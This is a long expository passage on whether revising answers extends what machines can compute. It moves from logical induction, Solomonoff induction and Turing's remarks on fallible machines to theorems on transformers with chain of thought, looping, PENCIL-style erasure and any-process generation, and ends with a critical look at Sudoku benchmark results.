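Theorists have designed idealized reasoners that do converge, including one that revises its own beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) aims to describe good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its reasoner assigns a probability to each of a finite list of statements on day 1, then revises those probabilities and adds more statements every day after that. A second program, called a deductive process, gradually lists the theorems of some formal system. Both are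 ordinary programs, so together they make up a fixed system.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain their standard for good beliefs by comparing a reasoner's probabilities to market prices. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it isn't. On a day when the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone may buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a finite amount.

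For example, a trader could compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation. Shares in the two must be worth the same, so if their prices kept differing, the trader could keep buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. A logical inductor has to correct such patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by first showing that for any permitted trader there are prices at which that trader makes no trades. They then combine more and more traders into a single "supertrader" as the days pass, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader makes no trades.

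A logical inductor can assign high probabilities to true statements long before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, the deductive process can confirm that output n is 0, 1 or 2 only by running the program, which may take until long after day n. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and, from then on, gives the claim about output n a probability near 1 by day n. *Logical Induction* sets no bound on how long this learning takes.

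A program can compute the prices for any given day, but no program can compute the prices that they approach in the limit. The price of every provable statement approaches 1, and the price of every disprovable one approaches 0. If a program could compute the limiting prices to within a quarter, we could use it to build a program S that always stops, answers "yes" to every provable statement and answers "no" to every disprovable one. For a formal system that is consistent and can describe computations, such as ordinary arithmetic, S can't exist:

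1. Build a program r that takes the text of a program p and runs S on the statement "p prints 0 when run on its own text". If S answers "yes", r prints 1. If S answers "no", r prints 0.
2. Run r on its own text. If S answers "yes", r prints 1. The record of that run then disproves the statement, so S should have answered "no".
3. If S answers "no", r prints 0. The record of that run then proves the statement, so S should have answered "yes".

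A halting oracle, however, can find the limiting prices to any accuracy by checking, for each day in turn, whether the price will ever again move by more than a given amount. Logical induction is thus closely related to convergent revision, except that a price can keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts, while the answers in Putnam's definition must eventually stop changing.

Even convergent revision cannot meet some ideals of reasoning. For example, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a true generalization should become certain of it. *Logical Induction* reports a 2013 theorem of Sawin and Demski that no computable process can even approximate beliefs that meet all three of these conditions: they satisfy Gaifman's ideal, are coherent in a weak sense, and don't rule out possibilities prematurely. The logical inductor meets the last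 two conditions but not Gaifman's.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, is a second example, and its variants fall on both sides of the line. Suppose a universal computer runs a program made of random coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A program of length 10 contributes 2⁻¹⁰ and one of length 20 contributes 2⁻²⁰, so strings that short programs can produce get more weight. To predict the next symbol after x, the theory compares the values of M for the possible continuations of x. For data from any computable source, it predicts almost as well as someone who knows the source. If that person makes E errors, Solomonoff's method is expected to make E plus a term of order √E.

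Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that no program can compute M. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol, 0 or 1, to which M gives a probability of at most one half. M would then give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But for any sequence generated by a program, this probability stays above some fixed positive number, so for large t the two bounds contradict each other.

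A program can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding to its estimate each time another one produces x. Like the halting guesser, it revises in only one direction. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio, M(xy) divided by M(x), where y is the continuation. Estimates of both keep rising, so the ratio can go up and down many times before it approaches its limit. Leike and Hutter prove that these ratios are limit-computable, but that no program can approach them from below.

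One variant of the prior isn't even limit-computable. It leaves out the contribution of programs that print a few symbols and then nothing more. Computing it requires determining which programs keep printing forever, which is the same kind of question as whether a program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer for which one limit can't compute this variant, though two nested limits are always enough.

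Leike and Hutter use the distinction to test theories of ideal reasoning. They hold that any ideal model should be at least limit-computable, since otherwise an ordinary computer couldn't even approximate it. A limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, which users can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer and which comes close to the right answer if it runs long enough.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's theory to agents that choose actions, passes the test only if it may choose any action whose value is within some small margin of the best. Leike and Hutter cite their earlier result that AIXI is limit-computable under this condition. When two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other forever, and an agent that always preferred the higher estimate would then never settle on either. If the agent switches only when the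 other action looks better by a clear margin, it makes finitely many switches and then keeps its choice.

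## The argument that intelligence itself needs revision without a final halt

Some writers treat trial-and-error computation as a clue to what intelligence is. They hold that a mind must be free to give wrong answers and take them back, and some add that a machine required to halt with a final answer can never be intelligent. They most often cite a text by Turing from eighteen years before Putnam and Gold published their definitions.

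### Turing on infallible machines

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early British electronic computer that had not yet been built. Near the end, he considered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

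Turing replied with a plea for "fair play". Designers could let the machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we tend to overlook these mistakes and give the mathematicians another chance. So "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it doesn't claim to be infallible. *Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) quotes a 1948 passage which repeats that freedom from error is "not a requirement for intelligence".

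The halting proof shows that a program that always stops with an answer must get some questions about halting wrong. Turing accepted such errors and proposed a machine that always answers but is sometimes wrong. An ordinary program can do this, so his proposal supports tolerating error but gives no reason to give up halting.

Learning theory later produced an exact example in which tolerating error helps. Case's *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* proves a 1978 theorem of Rolf Wiehagen about learners that see the values of an unknown function one by one and conjecture programs for it. Some classes of functions can be learned only if the learner may conjecture programs whose output contradicts values it has already seen, even though forbidding such conjectures seems sensible.

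In Case's example, the largest value of each function is the code number of a program for that same function. A learner can always conjecture the largest value seen so far, and it will settle on a correct program once the largest value of all turns up. No learner that obeys the rule can learn this class:

1. Write a program e that first outputs its own code number and after that only 0s and 1s. Its function belongs to the class.
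2. Before choosing each new value, e runs the learner on the data so far followed by 0, and on the data so far followed by 1. If one of these makes the learner change its conjecture, e chooses that value. Otherwise it chooses 0.
3. The learner must settle on a correct program p. From then on neither value changes its conjecture, so e keeps choosing 0.
4. The learner would therefore also conjecture p if the next value were 1. But p outputs 0 at that place, so the conjecture contradicts the data. Since any finite list of values can begin a function in the class, the learner has broken the rule on data it might really meet.

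### Kugel's argument

Peter Kugel, a computer scientist, argued in papers from 1986 and 2002 that computers limited to computing can only fake intelligence, a stronger claim than Turing's. In this narrow sense, a procedure computes something only if it ends, and its ending shows that the result is final.

Kugel argues that intelligent beings get from examples to general rules, as a child does when learning the meaning of a word. No finite number of examples guarantees the rule, so an intelligent system has to be free to keep revising its conjecture. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has compared this process at length with empirical science. Ordinary computers can keep revising too, so Kugel concludes that engineers should use them differently, which is a more hopeful message than "computers can't be intelligent" suggests. His later article *It's Time to Think Outside the Computational Box* suggests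 that systems of this kind might understand their users and generate their own programs from examples.

A sound theorem about learners that may revise and learners that get a single conjecture supports the step from examples to rules. But under that theorem, a learner succeeds only if it ends up with a correct program for every function in the class. Someone who stops after a thousand examples with a rule that works nine times out of ten fails by this standard, and human learners may well be like that. To show that intelligence requires more than halting programs, Kugel would need a task that people perform and halting programs can't. Case observes that nobody seems to argue that some people solve the halting problem. William Rapaport's draft *Will AI Succeed?* adds that no argument that cognition is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the halting proof.

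John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", refereed a paper by Kugel and recommended rejecting it. His *Report on Goedel's theorem and cognitive science, P. Kugel* (1989) calls the distinction between computable and computable in the limit neither novel nor very significant, and worth "at most a footnote". It also notes that a billion steps, the number in Kugel's paper, would not be enough to trust an answer. Given reasonable axioms for arithmetic, it isn't hard to construct a sentence that the system would reject only after more steps than that. McCarthy was right about novelty, since Putnam and Gold had published the idea 24 years earlier. A referee's opinion can't as easily settle whether the distinction matters.

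### Whether Turing held Kugel's view

Kugel attributed this view to Turing, based on the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing wrote that converting a brain or a machine into a universal machine, which will carry out any program, is "the extremest form of discipline", but that intelligence also needs initiative. Kugel took initiative to be the capacity to do more than compute.

The next pages of Turing's report count against this reading. Turing says one way to get initiative is to add it to a universal machine by programming, letting the machine make more and more choices until its behaviour follows from a few general principles. A universal machine running such a program is still computing. The report's typical problem requiring initiative has the form "find a number n such that…", and the crudest method is to test the integers in order, stopping when one has the required property.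 Turing added that it would be time to think again if someone found a problem obviously not of this form, which leaves some room for Kugel's view.

Other passages fit Kugel's argument better. Giving the mathematician "another chance" after a blunder sounds like trial and error, and the 1948 report describes a machine, worked out on paper, that learns this way. When the machine has no instruction for a situation, it picks one at random and enters it tentatively. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. But the training does end, since Turing used it to turn one such machine, with some added memory, into a universal machine and then declared it "ready for use".

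The 1947 lecture also contains a small example of repeated self-correction. To find the reciprocal of a number a without dividing, the ACE would start from a guess u and keep replacing it by

u + u(1 − au)

If a is 3 and the first guess is 0.3, the next two are 0.33 and 0.3333. The error, measured by 1 − au, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, and the machine leaves the loop once it is small enough. Turing compared this to an aeroplane that circles an aerodrome and asks permission to land after each circle. In the same lecture, he imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions "out of all recognition" and produces the kind of results its builders wanted, but much more efficiently. He felt that one would be obliged to regard it as showing intelligence. Lu's caching agent makes this sort of efficiency gain within one computability layer.

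Turing's best-known paper on machine intelligence (Turing 1950) limits its test to digital computers and never requires them to do more than compute. McCarthy thought Turing would almost certainly have rejected Kugel's thesis, and that seems right based on these texts.

### Inductive Turing machines

The mathematician Mark Burgin made the boldest claims for computation without a final halt. In his 2002 essay *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, he argues that a stereotype holds computers back, the belief that an algorithm has to stop when it gives a result.

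Burgin's inductive Turing machine has the same parts and kind of rules as an ordinary Turing machine, with a separate tape for output. If it stops, the output tape holds its result. If it runs forever but the output tape eventually stops changing, the tape's final contents also count as the result. The halting guesser therefore solves the halting problem when run on such a machine, and by the limit lemma these machines decide exactly the limit-computable problems. Burgin also described higher-order machines, in which another inductive machine arranges the memory beforehand. This amounts to putting one limit inside another.

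From this, Burgin concluded that such machines go beyond the Church–Turing thesis, would open new perspectives for artificial intelligence, and would be on sale long before DNA or quantum computers. The last prediction is odd, because a laptop running the halting guesser is already such a machine, apart from its finite memory.

Debugging, one of the essay's examples, shows how little a user would gain. No program can find the faults in every other program. An inductive machine can apply the halting guesser's method to crashes, and its final answers are all correct. But until a crash occurs, its users know no more than programmers already learn from testing their software.

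### The objection about output conventions

Many proposals for hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what Turing machines can do, depend on something nobody knows how to build, such as an oracle or a machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Inductive Turing machines need no new device. Critics of hypercomputation, the best known being the logician Martin Davis, saw this as a weakness, arguing that the machine is an ordinary one and only the convention for reading its output has changed. In 2006 Davis objected to Burgin that a result is useless unless someone can at least recognize it as the result.

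Two people could therefore watch the halting guesser print the same lines and still disagree about whether it has any output, and no experiment on it could show who was right.

Turing's 1936 machines also ran forever, as Petzold (2008) stresses in *Turing Machines That Run Forever*. But once such a machine writes a digit of its output, that digit stays, so a reader can use the first ten digits while the machine works on the eleventh. Burgin's convention doesn't guarantee that digits already written will stay the same.

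Inductive machines also don't violate the Church–Turing thesis in its original form. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that the thesis concerned human computation, meaning calculation by a person following fixed rules. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of an inductive Turing machine, but for some questions the clerk could never declare an answer final. Burgin's theorem about what these machines converge to is correct, but it doesn't expand what the clerk can calculate.

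The objection is weaker if it means that the limit convention is a trick. Every definition of computing includes some convention about output, and reading the tape when the machine halts is one of them. A convention would be a trick if it left the hard part to the reader, for example by stipulating that a blank tape means "yes" whenever the program in question halts. Under Burgin's convention, the machine puts the right answer on the tape after finitely many steps, and the answer stays there. But the reader gets no sign that the answer is final, so the disagreement is about how useful such an answer is.

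The objection does not apply to Turing's remark about infallibility, because the remark needs no new convention. In *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, Calude and Desfontaines (2014) develop an algorithm for the halting problem with a cut-off time, which is close to Turing's proposal. If a program can compute the cut-off, the halting proof implies that some answers will be wrong, however late the cut-off is.

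Kugel's argument holds up less well, because a machine that revises forever still computes every revision. It does "more than compute" only because Kugel reserves the word for procedures that end. His argument still supports the advice that a designer who wants a machine to learn general rules from examples should not make it declare any rule final.

### Correction grammars

Burgin also suggested, more modestly, that knowing a language might involve two sets of rules, one that generates expressions and another that removes some of them. Carlucci, Case and Jain call such a pair a correction grammar in *Learning Correction Grammars*. For example, a child's first set of rules might produce "walked", "talked" and "goed", and the second might remove "goed".

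The usual explanation for why people correct themselves as they speak is that they have a wrong rule or have misapplied a right one. Carlucci and colleagues explore whether the cause could be the form in which people store the rules. They ask whether a learner would get anything in return for the extra corrections.

Their grammars fit a classification, begun by Putnam, based on how many times an answer may change. Every grammar starts by excluding all expressions. An ordinary grammar may change its answer about each expression once, to include it. A correction grammar may change it twice, and grammars with further layers of correction may change it more often.

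The main theorem for grammars with a fixed limit is that, for every whole number k, there is a class of languages that some program can learn using grammars with k + 1 changes but no program can learn using grammars with k. The successful learner sees only expressions that belong to the language, in any order, and settles on one correct grammar. Learners using grammars with k changes fail even if someone tells them whether each expression belongs and they may switch forever between different correct grammars. All the languages in these classes are decidable, so each has an ordinary grammar, but no learner can reliably find it.

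To prove this, Carlucci and colleagues number the expressions and choose languages in which the lowest-numbered expression is the code of a correct grammar with k + 1 changes. The successful learner only has to read off that code. To defeat a learner restricted to k changes, they build a language in this class that differs from its conjectures. They include an expression that the conjectured grammar starts by excluding, then reverse their decision each time that grammar reverses its own. The grammar can reverse k times, so they need k + 1 changes, counting the original inclusion. The full proof has to do this for infinitely many expressions at once without undoing the result for earlier ones.

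The example is artificial, because no human language contains its own grammar in code. Another result in the paper, about functions that are zero everywhere except at finitely many places, is closer to ordinary learning. A program can learn these functions with ordinary grammars, but Efim Kinber had shown that it can't also keep its final grammar reasonably close in size to the smallest one, even on a very generous definition of "reasonably close". With correction grammars, a program can do both by combining the rule "always zero" with a short description of the exceptions.

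Loosening the limit on a grammar's corrections does not always make more classes learnable. A grammar might set its limit only when it makes its first correction, or it might be allowed to raise that limit later, once or several times. Each relaxation makes more classes learnable for a learner that must settle on a single grammar. But Carlucci and colleagues show that if the learner may keep switching between correct grammars, relaxations beyond the first add nothing.

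The objection about output conventions applies here too, though less strongly. A user of an ordinary grammar can list the expressions of the language and rely on each one as it appears, while a correction grammar may withdraw an expression it has already accepted. In general, no program can convert a correction grammar into an ordinary one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that this is why correction grammars can be easier to learn, since they carry less information. The easier learning that the theorem describes therefore comes with a grammar that is harder to use.

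The paper doesn't show that people store language this way. It reports no experiments on speakers and states that the model "has no pretension of modeling human self-correcting behaviour in more detail". In the model, a correction may come after any length of time, whereas speakers usually correct themselves within a sentence or two. The theorem also doesn't support the idea that minds exceed machines, because all its learners are programs. Case believes that people are essentially algorithmic, and sums up many of the Gödel-based arguments against this view as "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine."

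## The view that the answer depends on limits of time and memory

Both positions described so far allow a program unlimited time and memory. The third position limits both, and holds that within those limits, extra steps of the same model can move it into a larger complexity class, but not into a larger computability layer.

The design of transformers is the main reason to take this view seriously. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Some problems seem to need a chain of dependent steps that grows with the length of the question. One pass may have too few layers for such a chain, but the model makes another pass for each token it writes.

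### Four complexity classes

Theorists usually measure what one pass can do by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates acting on bits. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes, however many gates it has. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, n, so a problem needs a circuit for every n and a simple rule for generating them all. Below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

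TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The circuits' gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and each gate can take any number of inputs. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) TC⁰ includes finding a given digit of the product of two numbers and telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The circuit for a million bits is much wider than the one for ten bits, but it can have the same depth.

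Circuits for NC¹ have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, which is about 20 when n is a million. Suppose five cups in a row are shuffled a million times, and we have a list of the shuffles. A circuit can find the final order by merging the shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on for 20 rounds. Nobody knows how to find the order at constant depth.

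P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One of them is testing whether a number is prime, which a method from 2002 does in polynomial time, far faster than trial division.

PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount and sets no separate limit on time. Its typical problems are about games. Take the three conditions from the p, q and r puzzle: p or q is true; p is false or r is true; q is false or r is false. One player sets p, an opponent sets q, and the first player then sets r. The first player wins if all three conditions hold, but the opponent can always prevent this. If p is true, r has to be true, so the opponent makes q true. If p is false, the opponent makes q false. Even with hundreds of variables, a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for each, but the number of lines doubles with every variable.

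Each class contains the one before it, and most theorists believe that all four are different, but they have proved very little of this. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) notes that whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question, so nobody has proved that NC¹ differs from either one. Whether P equals PSPACE is also open. Everything in TC⁰ needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, so a theorem from the 1960s shows that TC⁰ is smaller than PSPACE. At least one of the three steps from TC⁰ up to PSPACE is therefore a real increase, but nobody knows which.

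### What extra written steps add

The survey collects proven results about transformers that write intermediate text, often called chain of thought, before they answer. In the table, the precision of the model's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of n, except in some of the results behind the last row.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
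| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can decide |

To prove the first row, theorists build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and join these circuits. The number of layers is constant, so the depth of the whole circuit is constant too. The circuit uses majority gates for attention, the operation in which each position takes a weighted average over other positions. If the precision is also constant, the transformer is in AC⁰, a provably smaller class than TC⁰ that lacks majority gates. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no transformer of this kind can find the final order of the cups in one pass for every list of shuffles.

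The second row is more surprising, because it means that a logarithmic number of extra passes is no better than none. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument that goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhiyuan Li and others. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and n is 1,024, so that log n is 10. The model could write only 1,024 different texts of ten tokens, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel. For each text, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. It can test all the tokens at the same time because the candidate text is already complete. Exactly one text passes every test, and the circuit outputs the answer that goes with it. For any fixed vocabulary, the number of texts of logarithmic length is polynomial in n, so the size of the circuit is polynomial too.

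The same argument covers text in which a model corrects itself, as long as all the drafts and criticisms together stay that short, but they are usually longer. A draft solution to a satisfiability puzzle has at least one token per variable, so rewriting it once takes about n steps. The complexity class depends on the number of tokens, and a single round of revision can contain many. With n steps, a transformer can solve the cup problem by writing down the order of the cups after each shuffle.

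For the fourth row, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The text doesn't contain the tape, so the transformer must compute which symbol is under the head. It adds up the movements to get the head's current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step. Conversely, an ordinary computer can calculate each token in polynomial time, so it can calculate polynomially many of them in polynomial time.

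The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume an idealized attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and gives no weight to the others. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Like the closure argument, they also leave out the context window, which limits how much text a real model can take into account.

The results also do not distinguish between a token that corrects a mistake and one that continues a calculation. The transformer that imitates a Turing machine never corrects a mistake. The gain comes from having more steps, and self-correction benefits because it adds steps.

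This partly answers Huang and colleagues, who asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer first. If a model answers a problem outside TC⁰ without first writing out any reasoning, its single pass must fail on some inputs, and further steps can correct those errors. But a model that writes out long reasoning before its first answer already benefits from extra steps, and a round of revision only adds more.

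### Padding and loops

A model can also do extra computation without writing anything. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal determined exactly which problems two such methods can solve. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more positions to work in but no more sequential steps. With polynomially many blanks, a transformer with idealized attention decides exactly the problems in TC⁰. Looping sends the output of the layers back through the same layers. If the number of loops grows with log n and the input has polynomial padding, the transformer decides exactly the problems in TC¹, whose circuits are like those of TC⁰ but have logarithmic depth. Allowing (log n)² loops gives TC², and so on. Because TC¹ contains NC¹, a padded, looped model can track a million shuffles of the cups with a number of loops proportional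 to the logarithm of a million (about 20 in base 2), while the model that wrote out its steps used a million tokens.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shows how a transformer can write fewer tokens by looping through its layers. The transformer simulates a Turing machine and runs the same layers L times for each token it writes. Within certain limits on L, the number of tokens and the context window both shrink by a factor of L. The total number of passes through the layers stays the same. Total storage also stays the same, because the model keeps a separate record for each loop. For example, if the machine uses a million cells of tape, the method without loops needs a window of about a million positions and about a thousand tokens for each of the machine's steps. With a thousand loops per token, it needs about a thousand positions and about one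 token per step, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes that someone has loaded the right records into the model before it starts, and Zhou and Lu do not claim that training would produce such a model. They conclude that written and hidden reasoning are "not two capabilities but two placements of the same general-purpose computation". If so, the number of corrections in a model's text is a poor guide to how much the model has revised.

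### A search over thirty choices

In all the written methods so far, the text only grows. A satisfiability puzzle with 30 variables can show what erasing might add. A program can search for a solution by backtracking. It sets the variables one at a time, trying "false" first for each. When a condition fails, it goes back to the most recent variable still set to "false", changes it to "true", and erases all the choices after it.

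On the p, q and r puzzle, the program sets p and q to false, which breaks the first condition. It changes q to true and sets r to false. All three conditions now hold, so it stops. (This is a different solution from the one in the opening example, and equally good.)

With 30 variables there are 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. In the worst case, the program has to try about that many, which would take twelve days at a thousand per second. But it never needs to store more than 30 choices, plus the puzzle and a little working space. Ten more variables would multiply the time by about a thousand and add ten choices to the memory.

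A model that can only append text could carry out the same search by writing each new choice after the last. But if it keeps all of its text in context, its memory use grows as fast as its running time, and it needs room for more than a billion tokens, nearly all of them about combinations it has already rejected.

### Erasing finished work

The person in Levy and colleagues' comparison could only add words to the whiteboard. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to erase them. It gives a transformer three new markers in its vocabulary. The model writes the first when it begins a piece of work, the second when it is ready to state the result, and the third after the result. When the third marker appears, ordinary software deletes the work and the markers, leaving only the result. One piece of work can contain others. In a backtracking search, for example, trying "p is false"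 is one piece of work, and if it fails, only a short note that it failed remains.

The main theorem is about memory. For any Turing machine that uses T steps and S cells of tape on some input, a fixed transformer with PENCIL's eraser can produce the same output by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, and its text never grows longer than a fixed multiple of S. The transformer imitates the machine one token per step, as before, but from time to time it writes out the current contents of the tape and erases the record that led to them.

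If the tape holds 1,000 symbols and the model copies it out as a summary after every step, the work increases a thousandfold. PENCIL instead waits until the text is more than twice as long as the summary would be. The model writes about 1,000 tokens of new steps before each 1,000-token summary, so the copying only about doubles the work. The proof assumes idealized attention and a particular way of encoding positions.

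An erasing transformer whose text stays polynomial in length can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, if it may run for as long as it needs. An appending transformer that keeps all its text in view and has the same limit on length can solve only problems in P. This is a real difference only if P is smaller than PSPACE, which is believed but unproved.

The comparison with a single pass doesn't depend on any such belief. A transformer that answers in a single pass stays within TC⁰, which is provably smaller than PSPACE. So an erasing model with polynomial memory can solve some problems that no transformer of the kind in the survey can solve in one pass, however large its fixed set of parameters. This is the firmest separation in the section, though the erasing model may need an enormous amount of time.

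Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers on the written record of a backtracking solver, with and without erasing. On game problems with ten variables, like the one about p, q and r, erasing cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. On ten-variable satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any solution exists, the erasing model answered all 100 test puzzles correctly, while the appending model got half right, no better than guessing. On Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners, the erasing model scored 97 per cent and the appending model 25 per cent.

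Both models had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off any longer text. This put the appending model at a severe disadvantage on the larger problems, as the theory describes. When the researchers removed the limit and used game problems with three to six variables, both methods could solve them, though the erasing model needed less computation to learn. This fits the view that the difference was mainly one of memory.

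### Any-process generation

Chenxiao Yang was also the lead author of *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which studies a different kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several passes. It can fill several at once and in any order, but the standard version never changes a position it has filled. The paper lets the model erase positions it has filled, and examines how much the model gains from these abilities.

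Filling several positions at once saves time on problems that split into parallel parts. For example, a model that does this can determine whether two points in a network are connected in a number of passes proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. The freedom to fill positions in any order adds almost nothing. If the model fills one position per pass, a left-to-right model of the same type can imitate it with a few extra layers by writing down each token along with its position.

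Memory limits what the standard model can compute. The model has S positions and fills each one once, so it makes at most S passes, each taking about S² operations. An ordinary computer can therefore do everything the model does in about S³ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a thousand positions, the model can do about a billion operations before every position is filled.

Any-process generation lifts this restriction. In each pass, the model can turn a filled position back into a mask, insert new masks and delete masks it doesn't need. Yang and colleagues prove that it can simulate any parallel computer in about the same number of steps and with about the same amount of memory. With polynomially many positions, it reaches PSPACE, as PENCIL does, because a text of fixed length can go through exponentially many states before it has to repeat one.

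Another of their theorems compares ways of generating strings. The symbols are a, b and their opposites, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, and adjacent opposites cancel. The task is to generate every string that cancels completely, such as a b b⁻¹ a⁻¹, and no others. A left-to-right model has to determine at each point whether the text so far cancels, because it may stop only if it does. That is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, every left-to-right transformer of constant depth fails at this task once the strings are long enough. An any-process model can generate the strings by inserting cancelling pairs at any position.

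This result supports self-correction less than it may appear to, because the construction switches off both deletion and restoring masks, so the model never undoes anything it has written. The left-to-right model it is compared with also has to produce the string directly, without intermediate steps. With enough of those steps, a transformer could check whether the text cancels before deciding to stop.

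Yang and colleagues also argue that appending models are bad at imitating editing models. If an appending model lists insertions and deletions instead of carrying them out, it has to work out how every earlier edit moved the text to find what is now in, say, the tenth position. They show that no constant-depth transformer can always do this in one pass, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that, as they further conjecture, this kind of bookkeeping is hard for NC¹. They accept that an appending model could do it with more intermediate steps, for example by writing out the current text from time to time.

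### Reusable memory without rewriting

A model that never rewrites anything can get the same gain if it ignores its older text, so these theorems do not show that revising is more powerful than continuing. Zhou and Lu report that Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that transformers that only append tokens, and attend only to a window of the s most recent ones, solve the same problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s.

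Such a model keeps the information it still needs by copying it to the end of the text, and the rest falls outside its window. In the search over 30 choices, it would write out the current choices after each change and read only the previous copy. The text would run to billions of tokens, but software could delete everything outside the window. The model would have enough memory for the search without ever changing a token it had written.

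PENCIL's eraser doesn't depend on mistakes either, since it deletes both successful work and failed attempts as soon as the result is available. Erasing a failed branch is self-correction in the ordinary sense, but erasing the steps behind a correct sum saves memory in the same way.

An agent that can edit a file also has reusable memory. Suppose software calls the same transformer repeatedly, each time giving it a short note of the current state and the symbol at a bookmark in the file. The transformer outputs a new note, a new symbol to put there and a direction to move the bookmark. The file then serves as the tape of a Turing machine and the transformer as its table of rules. With a file of polynomial length, this agent can solve any problem in PSPACE, although the transformer writes only a few tokens per call and never revises them.

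The theorems show that it matters whether a system can reuse its memory. Many existing agents can do so by editing files, so this power isn't unique to rewriting models. What a model can compute depends partly on the software that controls what stays in its context. Zhou and Lu also draw this conclusion from a 2026 paper by Guanyu Cui and others.

### Sudoku and other small tests

Yang and colleagues tested any-process generation on Sudoku and compared its score with results that Jaeyeon Kim and others had published for models that don't rewrite.

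| Model | Training puzzles | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending, no guidance on order | 1.8 million | 42 million | 9.73% |
| Appending, with guidance on order | 1.8 million | 42 million | 87.18% |
| Masked diffusion, best rule for choosing cells | 1.8 million | 6 million | 89.49% |
| Any-process generation | 100 | 1.2 million | 99.28% |

The contrast in training data is much smaller than it looks. The 100 puzzles were hard ones, and the researchers recorded every step that a backtracking solver took on them. Each puzzle supplied about 25,000 examples of how to get from one state of the grid to the next, so the model learned from about 2.5 million examples in all. These included marks for the start of a branch and for the place where a branch had failed. The model was learning to carry out a search method that someone had already written. (The figure of 1.2 million parameters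 is also doubtful. The network that the paper describes, with six layers of width 256, would normally have nearly five million, which is still fewer than its rivals.)

Unlike the others, the any-process model could therefore rewrite and had detailed instruction in backtracking. It could also take far more steps. A standard masked model fills each cell once, while the solver's record for a hard puzzle has thousands of steps. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed. One reason for caution is that, in published results, a better rule for choosing which cell to fill next raised the masked model's accuracy from 6.88 to 89.49 per cent without any rewriting.

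A score on this test cannot reveal a larger complexity class, just as it cannot reveal a larger computability layer. A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input, and the grids in this test are all 9 × 9. The version of Sudoku that theorists have proved hard allows grids of any size.

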